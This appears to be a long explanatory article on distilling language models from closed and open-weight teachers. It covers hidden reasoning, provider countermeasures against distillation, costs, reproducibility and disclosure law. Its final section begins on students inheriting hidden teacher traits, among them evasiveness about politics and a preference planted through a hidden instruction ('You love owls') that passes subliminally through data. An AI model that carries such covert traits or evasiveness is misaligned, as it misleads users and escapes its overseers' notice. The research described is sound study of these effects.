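It would be hard to repeat the s1 project with a current closed model. In early 2025, Google's service returned Gemini's reasoning along with the answer, and Muennighoff and colleagues simply saved both. The main closed providers now return much less:

| Provider | What a developer receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer and, in some settings, encrypted reasoning, but no raw reasoning text |
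| Google | The answer by default, a summary of the reasoning on request, and an encrypted record |
| Anthropic | The answer and encrypted reasoning |

The encrypted records let a model continue its earlier reasoning in a later turn, but the developer can't read them. Google's *Thought signatures* says that some Gemini requests must include the earlier records. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that the developer can read, but a summary tends to leave out the false starts and corrections that seem to have helped the s1 student.

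Developers still pay for reasoning they can't see. OpenAI bills it as output and says it can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If an answer has 500 visible tokens and 9,500 hidden ones, the developer can train on only 5 per cent of the output it pays for.

How much this matters depends on the task and the student. A small student may learn better from the short visible solution, and a message classifier can be trained on the labels alone. The university group would lose more, because its dataset would contain finished solutions but not how the teacher found them or which approaches it abandoned. With an open-weight teacher, the group can publish the full traces and let others shorten them for smaller students.

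### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Providers also try to stop people from obtaining the hidden reasoning. Anthropic has built software to detect requests meant to extract Claude's reasoning for use as training data. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction that ties each encrypted piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed, the service returns an error. The restriction applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On several of these models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

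The restriction also affects developers who have no interest in distillation. An agent that works for hours may summarise its early messages to save space or gain a new tool partway through, and either change can now cause an error. Anthropic lets developers drop the affected reasoning so that the request goes through, but warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens. It has added its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, so developers' main burden may be adapting their software once. It doesn't give figures for the extra tokens or the adaptation work.

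A more ambitious defence is to change the model's output so that a student learns less from it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was developing such safeguards and intended them not to make Claude worse for legitimate customers. That is difficult because a customer and a distiller can send the same request and need the same correct answer. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues looked at earlier research on defences, including methods that slow imitation by sacrificing some of the model's performance, and concluded that the trade-off was often too severe for practical use. Newer methods may do better, but a provider should have to show this by measuring its model's accuracy with and without the defence.

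### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation models "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy. The student reasoning models of early 2025 fit this description. On AIME 2024, the s1 model solved one fewer problem than Gemini, and a 32B student trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6, compared with R1's 79.8.

Even a student that only imitates its teacher sometimes outperforms it. Busbridge and colleagues found some students with a lower loss than their teachers, which their formula can't represent because its second term is always positive. Ye and colleagues' 14B student scored 52.1 on the chat test, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. I wouldn't read much into that difference, because GPT-4o did the grading and the student had already scored 50.0 before it learned anything from GPT-5-Chat.

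Checking the teacher's answers is a more reliable way to help a student outperform its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves each of 1,000 hard problems in one attempt out of five. If the developer collects ten attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct ones, about 890 of the problems will have at least one correct solution. The student then trains on much more accurate answers than the teacher would produce in a single attempt, and it may learn to solve more than a fifth of such problems on its first attempt. This also works with a closed teacher, since the developer needs only the teacher's text and a way to check it. Checking the final answer can still let through a solution that is right by luck.

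Reinforcement learning goes further than training on a teacher's text because the student learns from checks on its own attempts. No teacher's ability limits the reward, so in principle the student can keep improving after it has overtaken every available teacher. But the student needs some successful attempts to be rewarded for, and a teacher's text can help it reach that point.

The Qwen3 experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can also have a narrower effect, making the student more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. It raised the student's average score on AIME 2024, but the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0 per cent. On-policy distillation raised that share to 93.3 per cent. The increase could mean that the teacher taught the student something new, but it amounts to only one problem on a 30-problem test.

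Developers can combine the two methods. LMSYS's software can add a task-completion reward to the teacher's token-by-token scores, so the student gets detailed guidance without being rewarded only for imitation. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes an attempt to take the student past its teacher by pushing it further in the direction in which the teacher differs from a reference model. In one variant, the reference is the teacher before reinforcement learning, which a developer can use only if the teacher's owner has released both versions of the teacher.

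All of this depends on being able to check the student model's answers. Developers can compare its mathematical answers with known results and run the code it writes. Much of what a general assistant does, such as advising someone on a difficult letter, has no such test, so the reward has to come from the judgement of people or another model. A developer could therefore train a student that beats its teacher at mathematics and code but still depends on the teacher's judgement for everything else.

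## What a dataset costs from each kind of model

Model services charge for every token the teacher model generates, including wrong answers and hidden reasoning, so the price per token alone isn't enough to work out what a usable example costs.

### The cost of one usable example

OpenAI charges a separate price for each category of token, and other services do much the same. Input tokens, which the developer sends, are cheaper than output tokens, which the model writes. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the teacher writes 10,000, and the prices per million tokens are $2 for input and $10 for output. The attempt costs $0.002 + $0.10, or $0.102. If half the attempts fail the checks, each usable example costs twice that.

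The failed attempts also have to be checked, so the acceptance rate affects the cost of checking too:

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}} + k}{a}$$

- $C$ is the cost of one usable example.
- $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output tokens in one attempt, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are their prices.
- $k$ is the cost of checking one attempt.
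- $a$ is the acceptance rate.

If people also read the examples that pass, the cost of their time per example is added after the division by $a$.

Judging synthetic data can cost far more than generating it. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model write about 105,000 conversations, each ending in two alternative answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged 32 times which answer in each pair was better. Writing the conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67. On average, 92 per cent of the votes on a pair agreed, so many added little. Eight votes per pair would have cut the total to about $280.

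### Discounts and hidden reasoning

Data generation is usually not urgent, so it suits batch processing, in which the provider returns the answers later at a lower price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the batch price as half the standard price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same discount, and Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, also offers it.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of input that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. The developer typically pays 1.25 times the input price the first time the text is sent. When later requests reuse the text, it costs 10 per cent of the input price on GPT-6 models and 2.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5.2.

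The company with the message classifier would benefit most from caching. Suppose it uses GPT-6 Sol to label 200,000 messages. Each request contains 2,000 tokens of instructions and a 100-token message, and each label is 5 tokens long. At batch prices, this costs $425 without caching and about $65 if nearly every request reuses the stored instructions. The company could also consider Fireworks AI's Rune, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of questions and for which Fireworks charges only for input.

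Caching hardly helps with long reasoning, where output accounts for nearly the whole bill. That output includes hidden reasoning at OpenAI, as the previous section described, and also at Anthropic, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. With these terms added, the formula becomes:

$$C = \frac{d\,\bigl[n_{c}\,p_{c} + n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + (n_{v}+n_{h})\,p_{\text{out}}\bigr] + k}{a}$$

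Here $d$ is 0.5 for batch work and 1 otherwise, $n_c$ and $p_c$ are the number and price of reused input tokens, $n_{\text{in}}$ is now the number of new input tokens only, and $n_v$ and $n_h$ are the numbers of visible and hidden output tokens.

Because $n_h$ varies between models, a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. CloudZero reports that Fable 5.2's token prices were 20 per cent below its predecessor's, but its cost per task at maximum effort was roughly double. That implies about two and a half times as many billed tokens per task. Developers should therefore base their budget on the bill for a small trial at the effort setting they plan to use.

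### Prices in late 2026

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second. Prices for closed models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's general price list and OpenAI's price list from late September. Prices for open-weight models come from *Models & Pricing* by Doubleword, a company that hosts such models.

| Model | Type | Standard | Batch |
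|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 10.00 / 50.00 | 5.00 / 25.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 8.00 / 40.00 | 4.00 / 20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.00 / 20.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 2.00 / 10.00 | 1.00 / 5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 2.00 / 10.00 | 1.00 / 5.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 1.40 / 4.40 | 0.70 / 2.20 |
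| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 1.32 / 3.96 | 0.66 / 1.98 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 0.45 / 3.00 | 0.25 / 1.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.30 |

The strongest open-weight model costs a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2, but open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna's output is cheaper than that of any open-weight model in the table.

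The price of an open-weight model also depends on who hosts it, and can depend on the time of day. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine hosts whose peak-hour output prices range from $0.42, during a promotion, to $1.20. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets off-peak prices at half the peak rate, and peak hours make up only 35 of the 168 hours in a week. DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4 Pro is the same as Doubleword's batch price for that model.

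### When it pays to run the model oneself

A developer who rents hardware pays by the hour, whether or not the model is writing anything. If the hardware costs $h$ per hour and produces $r$ output tokens in that time, each token costs $h/r$. The cost of generating $V$ tokens is then

$$S + \frac{h}{r}\,V$$

where $S$ is the cost of setting up the system and testing it. A paid service charges $pV$, where $p$ is its price per output token with the cost of the prompt included. Setting the two equal gives the volume at which they cost the same:

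$$V^{*} = \frac{S}{p - h/r}$$

Above $V^{*}$, it is cheaper for the developer to run the model themselves. If $h/r$ is at least $p$, no such volume exists, because running the model saves nothing per token. Rejected attempts count towards $V$, so with a low acceptance rate the developer reaches $V^{*}$ with fewer accepted examples.

Renting chips to run DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the price of the hosted model only if each chip produces about 1,260 output tokens per second, all the time, and that excludes set-up costs. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, so it fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which have 180 gigabytes of memory each. Together AI rents B200s for $9.29 per chip-hour, or about $74 an hour for the server. The hosted model costs about $2.05 per million output tokens at the batch price, with 1,000 tokens of prompt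 for every 10,000 of output.

It isn't clear that a small team could reach this speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports a cost of $0.30 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens per second. This assumes a very large cloud company's cost of owning the chip, which SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts at $1.73 an hour. Together, these figures imply that each chip processes about 1,600 tokens per second. But the test used 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, so only about 180 of those were output.

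A job with short prompts and long answers should produce output much faster than that, especially since nobody is waiting for the replies, but long answers take up more memory while the model generates them. A one-hour trial to measure the actual speed would cost about $74.

If each chip produced 2,000 output tokens per second, the cost would be $1.29 per million tokens. With $3,000 for set-up, renting would break even with the batch service at about 4 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, the cost would be $2.58 per million, and renting would never be cheaper than the batch service. It could still seem cheaper if compared with DeepSeek's peak price, because the break-even volume would then be only about 2 billion tokens.

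A company that owns its chips and runs them at $1.73 per chip-hour pays $0.48 per million tokens even at the slower speed, less than a quarter of the hosted price. Few buyers can match a large cloud company's costs, but a university with spare time on suitable chips may pay for little more than the electricity. Long rentals are also cheaper. Together AI's *NVIDIA H200 Pricing & Specs* lists a price of $5.99 per hour on demand and $3.99 per hour for a reservation of 91 to 180 days, but the discount doesn't help someone who needs the chips for three days.

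### A budget for 100,000 reasoning examples

Suppose the university group wants 100,000 usable mathematics problems with worked solutions. The closed teachers are an option only if their terms allow the project. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- Each attempt uses 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, whichever teacher writes it.
- The group pays batch prices and doesn't use caching.
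- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves each new problem independently, and the group keeps the example if the two final answers agree. This costs about $0.002 per attempt if Flash writes about 6,000 tokens.
- Self-hosting uses eight rented B200s and costs $3,000 to set up, mostly for an engineer's time.

| Teacher | 90% accepted | 50% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $22,900 | $41,200 | $206,000 |
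| GPT-6 Sol | $5,900 | $10,600 | $53,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $500 | $900 | $4,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted | $5,900 | $10,600 | $53,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hosted | $2,500 | $4,500 | $22,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, self-hosted, 1,000 tokens per second per chip | $6,100 | $8,600 | $30,800 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, self-hosted, 2,000 tokens per second per chip | $4,700 | $6,000 | $17,900 |

The cost ranking changes with the acceptance rate, even when every teacher has the same rate. At 90 per cent, the slower self-hosted system costs slightly more than GPT-6 Sol, but at 50 per cent it costs less because its set-up cost is spread over more attempts. The faster self-hosted system becomes cheaper than the hosted service when the acceptance rate falls below about 25 per cent.

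In practice, different teachers have different acceptance rates. A cheap teacher keeps its advantage as long as

$$\frac{a_{\text{cheap}}}{a_{\text{dear}}} > \frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{dear}}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of writing and checking one attempt. If 90 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's examples passed, hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro would be cheaper as long as more than about 38 per cent of its own did. Against Claude Fable 5.2, it would need only about 10 per cent.

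By these thresholds, a cheap teacher is the better choice for ordinary mathematics, and a strong one is better for problems that a cheap teacher almost never solves. On a fixed list of very hard problems, a weak teacher might fail every time, so no budget would be enough. When the teacher writes its own problems, a high acceptance rate can also mean that the problems are too easy. The group should compare how hard the accepted problems are before it chooses GPT-6 Luna for $900.

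The table also favours the closed models by treating every usable example as equally complete. If 9,500 of the 10,000 output tokens are hidden, as in the earlier example, the group gets only 50 million visible tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 for its $41,200, or about $820 per million. Hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro would supply a billion tokens, including the reasoning traces, for about $4.50 per million.

The group might pay less than list price for Claude, as Anthropic says academic and research discounts may be available. An 89 per cent discount would make Fable cost about as much as hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro at the same acceptance rate.

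### More data from a cheaper teacher

A developer with a fixed budget can generate a large dataset with a cheap teacher model or a small one with an expensive teacher. In experiments comparing the two, the cheap teacher has mostly given better results, up to a point.

In AgoraBench, Kim and colleagues had cheaper models generate up to 50,000 new examples, then compared student models trained on them with students trained on 10,000 examples from GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini's 50,000 examples cost 3.4 times less than GPT-4o's 10,000 and produced better students in mathematics and instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B's set, also larger than GPT-4o's, produced better students in code. At the prices Kim and colleagues used, it must have cost at least nine times less than GPT-4o's.

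The cheap teachers gave better results for less money, so this wasn't a test of equal spending. For the price of GPT-4o's 10,000 examples, GPT-4o mini could have generated about 170,000. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training the student, which rises with the size of the dataset. That cost matters more for a company that will repeat the training many times than for someone training one small student.

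An earlier paper, *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), compared two of Google's Gemma 2 models as teachers, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, on the same computing budget. The smaller model needs about a third of the computing power per token, so it could write three solutions for every one from the larger model. Its solutions covered more of the problems and were more varied, but more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Students trained on them still generally did better than those trained on the larger model's solutions. Both models are now old, and the price of a hosted model no longer follows its size closely, so a developer today should compare teachers by price instead of parameter count.

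Banerjee and colleagues compared synthetic and human preference data by training three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, spending the same amount on each kind of data. A synthetic example cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples.

At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did as well as the human data or better. Human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, it still trailed at that budget. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds didn't help. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries, the mixtures won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons with a reference answer, against 59 per cent for human data alone and 72 per cent for the best synthetic result.

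This advantage may be smaller than it appears. The $1.30 figure is based on the cost of a different dataset, though the result held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60. Another language model judged the student models' answers, and it may have favoured text written by a model. It agreed with two of the researchers on 66 to 78 per cent of a small sample, about as often as they agreed with each other. The human datasets also varied greatly in quality. One existing dataset, which infers people's preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models worse than before training.

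All the models in this experiment were open-weight, partly because the researchers wanted exact token counts and teachers that wouldn't change during the study, so it doesn't compare open-weight teachers with closed ones. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. When the budget rose to $1,000, the win rate in helpfulness comparisons for Olmo 3 7B fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent, and the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

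Banerjee and colleagues attribute this limit to the quality of the data, which all came from one small teacher and one judge. A developer who reaches a similar limit should spend the rest of the budget on a better or different teacher instead of more text from the same one. The developer can find the limit by training on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples before paying for 100,000.

### Costs missing from the price list

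Prices can change before a long project ends. DeepSeek once listed V4 Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens, but by September 2026 it was charging $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting NVIDIA's older H100 chip had also risen, by 40 per cent. Spheron, which rents out chips itself, reports that one competitor more than doubled its H100 price within ten weeks. Prices also differ between companies, ranging from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

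A provider can also change which model answers requests. According to Yotta Labs (2026), DeepSeek announced in September that V4.1 Flash would answer all requests for V4 Pro, at Flash prices, but dropped the plan before it took effect. The change would have lowered the bill, but a group halfway through generating a dataset with V4 Pro would have ended up with data from two models.

According to Finout, when a request to Claude Fable 5 looked like distillation, Anthropic redirected it to the weaker Opus 4.8, told the user, and charged Opus prices. Redirects, including those for security and biology, happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The rate could be much higher for someone requesting 200,000 similar mathematics problems. If the group wanted only Fable's text, it would have to pay for the Opus answers and discard them.

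Losing access altogether costs more. At least one disruption has made Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily unavailable to customers, and Anthropic can suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the no-compete clause. If the university group lost access after 60,000 of its 100,000 examples, it would already have spent about $24,700 at a 50 per cent acceptance rate. It could finish with another teacher and accept a mixed dataset, or start again and lose the money. Hosts also withdraw open-weight models, but the group could then run the same weights through another host or on rented hardware.

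Training a student inside a closed provider's service carries a similar risk. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users. Existing customers can start training jobs only for the coming months, and their finished models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models.

A licence dispute could force a developer to replace a finished dataset. The expected cost is

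$$q\,(R + T + L)$$

where $q$ is the probability that this happens, $R$ is the cost of generating the data again, $T$ is the cost of retraining the student, and $L$ is the income lost in the meantime. For the university group, suppose the probability is 5 per cent, new data costs $4,500 and retraining costs $20,000. The expected cost is about $1,200, which is small beside the price of the original dataset from Claude Fable 5.2. For the company selling a general assistant, suppose retraining costs $2 million and it loses $3 million in sales. The same 5 per cent chance then costs it about $250,000, more than Claude Fable 5.2's bill for the whole dataset at a 10 per cent acceptance rate.

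## Whether the data can be reproduced and audited

A developer who budgets for replacing a dataset assumes that they can still generate one like it. That depends on whether the teacher model is still available and on how carefully they recorded the way they generated the original.

When people call a dataset reproducible, they may mean that others can train on exactly the same text, that someone could generate an equivalent set with different wording, or that an outsider could audit how the examples came about. Each needs something different from the teacher:

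| Aim | Open-weight teacher | Closed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the same dataset | Possible with a saved copy | Possible with a saved copy, if the terms allow sharing it |
| Regenerating an equivalent dataset | Possible as long as someone has the weights | Possible only while the provider offers the same model |
| Auditing how it was made | Records can be tested by running the teacher again | Records can't cover the provider's hidden instructions and filters |

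Using a closed model is no real disadvantage for the first aim, because saved text doesn't change when the teacher model is no longer available. The text also takes little storage. If the university group makes 200,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the output comes to about 8 gigabytes, including the attempts that fail the checks. The files for Kimi K3 are nearly 200 times as large.

Suppose a reader finds the same mistake in 300 of the group's problems about compound interest. The group can delete the problems whichever teacher model it used, but to find out whether the prompt or the teacher caused the mistake, it has to change the prompt and run the same teacher again.

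### How a closed teacher changes or disappears

Closed providers retire their models regularly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

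Notice of a model's shutdown can be shorter than the general rule suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how retiring a model can make research harder to reproduce. It was the better teacher in the experiment on proofs about Rust programs. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 30 November. Researchers can now generate new records with it only if a partner such as Amazon, which sets its own schedule, still offers it. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement, but repeating the experiment with it would test a different teacher.

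AgoraBench, the 2024 comparison of six teachers, will soon have the same problem. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and GPT-4o mini is due to shut down on the same day as GPT-4o. None of the benchmark's three closed teachers will then be available from its maker's standard service. Anyone with the weights will still be able to run the three Llama models.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again "at some point", but researchers can't plan on having that access. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, which is more likely to suit a company than a university group.

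Hosts of open-weight models can give even less notice, though their customers can run the same weights elsewhere. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, notifies customers 14 days before it removes a model.

A provider can also change a teacher model before retiring it. Developers can reduce this risk by version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name that the provider could later assign to a newer model. A name ending in "latest" is a poor choice for a dataset that will take months to generate.

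Even if a developer pins the model version, the provider can revise its hidden instructions or adjust a filter without changing the model's name. When Anthropic redirected suspicious Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, it told the user, so a developer could label those answers. If a filter shortens or rewrites answers without notice, the developer can't label them, and data regenerated later may differ for reasons nobody outside the company can identify.

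Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k. The last two limit the model's choice to more likely tokens. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. That may be enough for a chatbot, but a data maker who previously used a temperature of 0.7 can't set it on the new version.

Developers can lose even their own materials if they store them with the provider. OpenAI scheduled its system for saving reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move their prompts into their own code. A team that missed the deadline could lose the prompts it used to generate its dataset, even if the model was still available.

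### Why open weights don't guarantee identical text

A downloaded model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero. At that setting, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so there is no deliberate randomness, but the way computers round numbers can still change the answer.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice. Each time it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

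A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. The order can depend on what other people are doing, because a server handles several requests together in a batch:

1. The server combines a developer's request with whatever other requests have arrived.
2. The software divides long sums among the parts of the chip, and chooses the division partly by the size of the batch.
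3. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and therefore the scores.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the change can put the other one first.
5. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can differ as well.

In an invented example, a model on a busy server might score "Queens" at 14.2503 and "New" at 14.2501, and so choose "Queens". When the server is quiet, the scores might be 14.2502 and 14.2504, and the model would choose "New".

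For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

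The results of a model's calculations change when the batch size changes. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the unpredictable order in which the parts of a chip finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this usually isn't the cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, and the steps a model uses to generate text generally don't depend on which part finishes first.

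The researchers therefore rewrote three operations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. One of them is attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to use four parts of the chip at once, and split them differently at another time. The new version always uses groups of 256, so 1,000 tokens make three full groups and a last group of 232. With all three changes, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

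This method, called batch-invariant inference, slowed generation. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. On rented hardware, the improved version would cost about 60 per cent more per token. The researchers hadn't tried hard to optimise it. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running open-weight models.

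Batch-invariant software can still produce different text on a different chip or in a different version, since either can change the rounding. Most data makers also use a temperature above zero to get varied examples. To repeat those exactly, they need identical scores and the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

For most purposes, exact repetition isn't worth the effort. There is no obvious reason why small rounding differences would make answers better or worse overall, so a second dataset from the same weights, prompts and filters should be about as useful as the first. The developer can check this by comparing the acceptance rates and training a student on each set. Exact repetition is more useful in an audit, where it can confirm that a particular teacher generated a particular example.

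### How one research team handled this

In their November 2026 budget study, Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly so that other researchers could audit and repeat the work without paying for access to a closed model. They also wanted control over the sampling settings and the chat template (the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends), which closed services don't always expose.

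Their records are a good model for others. They name the exact model that wrote the conversations and the one that judged them, describe how they filtered the data, and published their code. They also report how many helpfulness pairs they had before removing ties (105,882) and in the final set (105,005), so someone repeating the work can tell whether the filter works the same way.

Another team that ran the code would probably get different conversations, for the reasons above. The preference labels should be easier to reproduce, because each one is the majority of 32 votes and a few changed votes would rarely reverse it.

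### What disclosure laws require

Researchers choose how much to document, but companies that release models are now legally required to provide some documentation. This requirement concerns the trained model, not the dataset as a separate product.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

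Developers must use a template, which the Commission published in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A section on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, including distillation and feedback for reinforcement learning. The developer must state:

- whether it created synthetic data for training, or had someone else create it
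- whether the data is text, images, audio, video or something else
- which general-purpose models on the market generated it, with links to their own summaries where available
- information about any other models it used, such as its own unreleased ones.

The requirement to name the teacher model could help closed providers, which struggle to prove how customers used their models' answers. A company that trained a competing assistant on Claude's text would have to name Claude in its summary or publish a false one. The Commission lists this kind of transparency among its aims and specifically mentions distillation.

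But the template has two gaps. If a developer trains on a synthetic dataset that anyone can download, it reports the dataset with its other public data instead. It must name the dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used for the model. Otherwise a general description is enough, and the developer doesn't have to name the teacher in either case. The section also excludes the use of models to clean or enrich data, so a developer probably doesn't have to name a model that only graded web pages for a filter.

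The template also does not require developers to disclose their prompts, their filters or the exact amount of synthetic data. Its list of teacher models helps an outsider start an audit, but it is far too little information to regenerate the data.

#### California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose much less about synthetic data. It applies to generative AI systems, free or paid, released since 2022 and available to Californians. The first disclosures were due on 1 January 2026. Developers must cover twelve topics on their websites. The last, in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Developers may explain why they needed the data, but that item does not require them to name the teacher model.

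The law's definition of synthetic data generation is also an awkward fit for distillation. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This describes a teacher model that invents new problems from worked examples quite well, but less clearly covers one that only answers questions, because the answers needn't resemble the questions.

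The law has no general exemption for small developers or open-weight models, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It also covers models substantially changed by fine-tuning. The university group would therefore probably have to post a summary if Californians could download its mathematics model. The company with the private message classifier wouldn't have to, because the public can't use the classifier.

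Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, so the disclosure duty remains in force. The law sets no penalty, but the state could probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

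The disclosures so far suggest that xAI has little reason to worry, at least about revealing its teacher models. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems as a group and lists synthetic data as one broad source among several.

### What a dataset's documentation should record

A developer who wants others to be able to rebuild or check a dataset has to record far more than either law requires:

- **Teacher.** The exact version and, for open weights, a checksum, which is a short code that changes if the files do. If the teacher's own teachers are known, list them too.
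- **Access.** The provider or host, the dates of generation, and a copy of the licence and terms in force at the time.
- **Prompts.** The full instructions, seed examples and chat template, and where any existing questions came from.
- **Settings.** The temperature, other sampling controls, reasoning effort and random seed, with a note of any that the service didn't let the developer set.
- **Software and hardware.** For a self-hosted teacher, the program version, the type of chip and the number format of the weights.
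- **Raw output.** Every answer before editing, including rejected ones, with the name of the model that actually replied.
- **Checks.** The filters in order, any grading model and its prompt, the pass mark, the acceptance rate and any changes people made by hand.
- **Links between records.** An identifier on each example that leads back to its teacher, prompt, settings and checks.

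## What else the student inherits from its teacher

Good records let a developer trace an error in a dataset to its source, but a student can also pick up traits from its teacher that no reader would notice in the data. Researchers have found students that inherited their teacher's preference for a particular animal, its evasiveness about politics and its habits of phrasing. It is less clear whether students also learn to refuse the requests their teacher refuses.

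### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

The strangest of these effects is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls."
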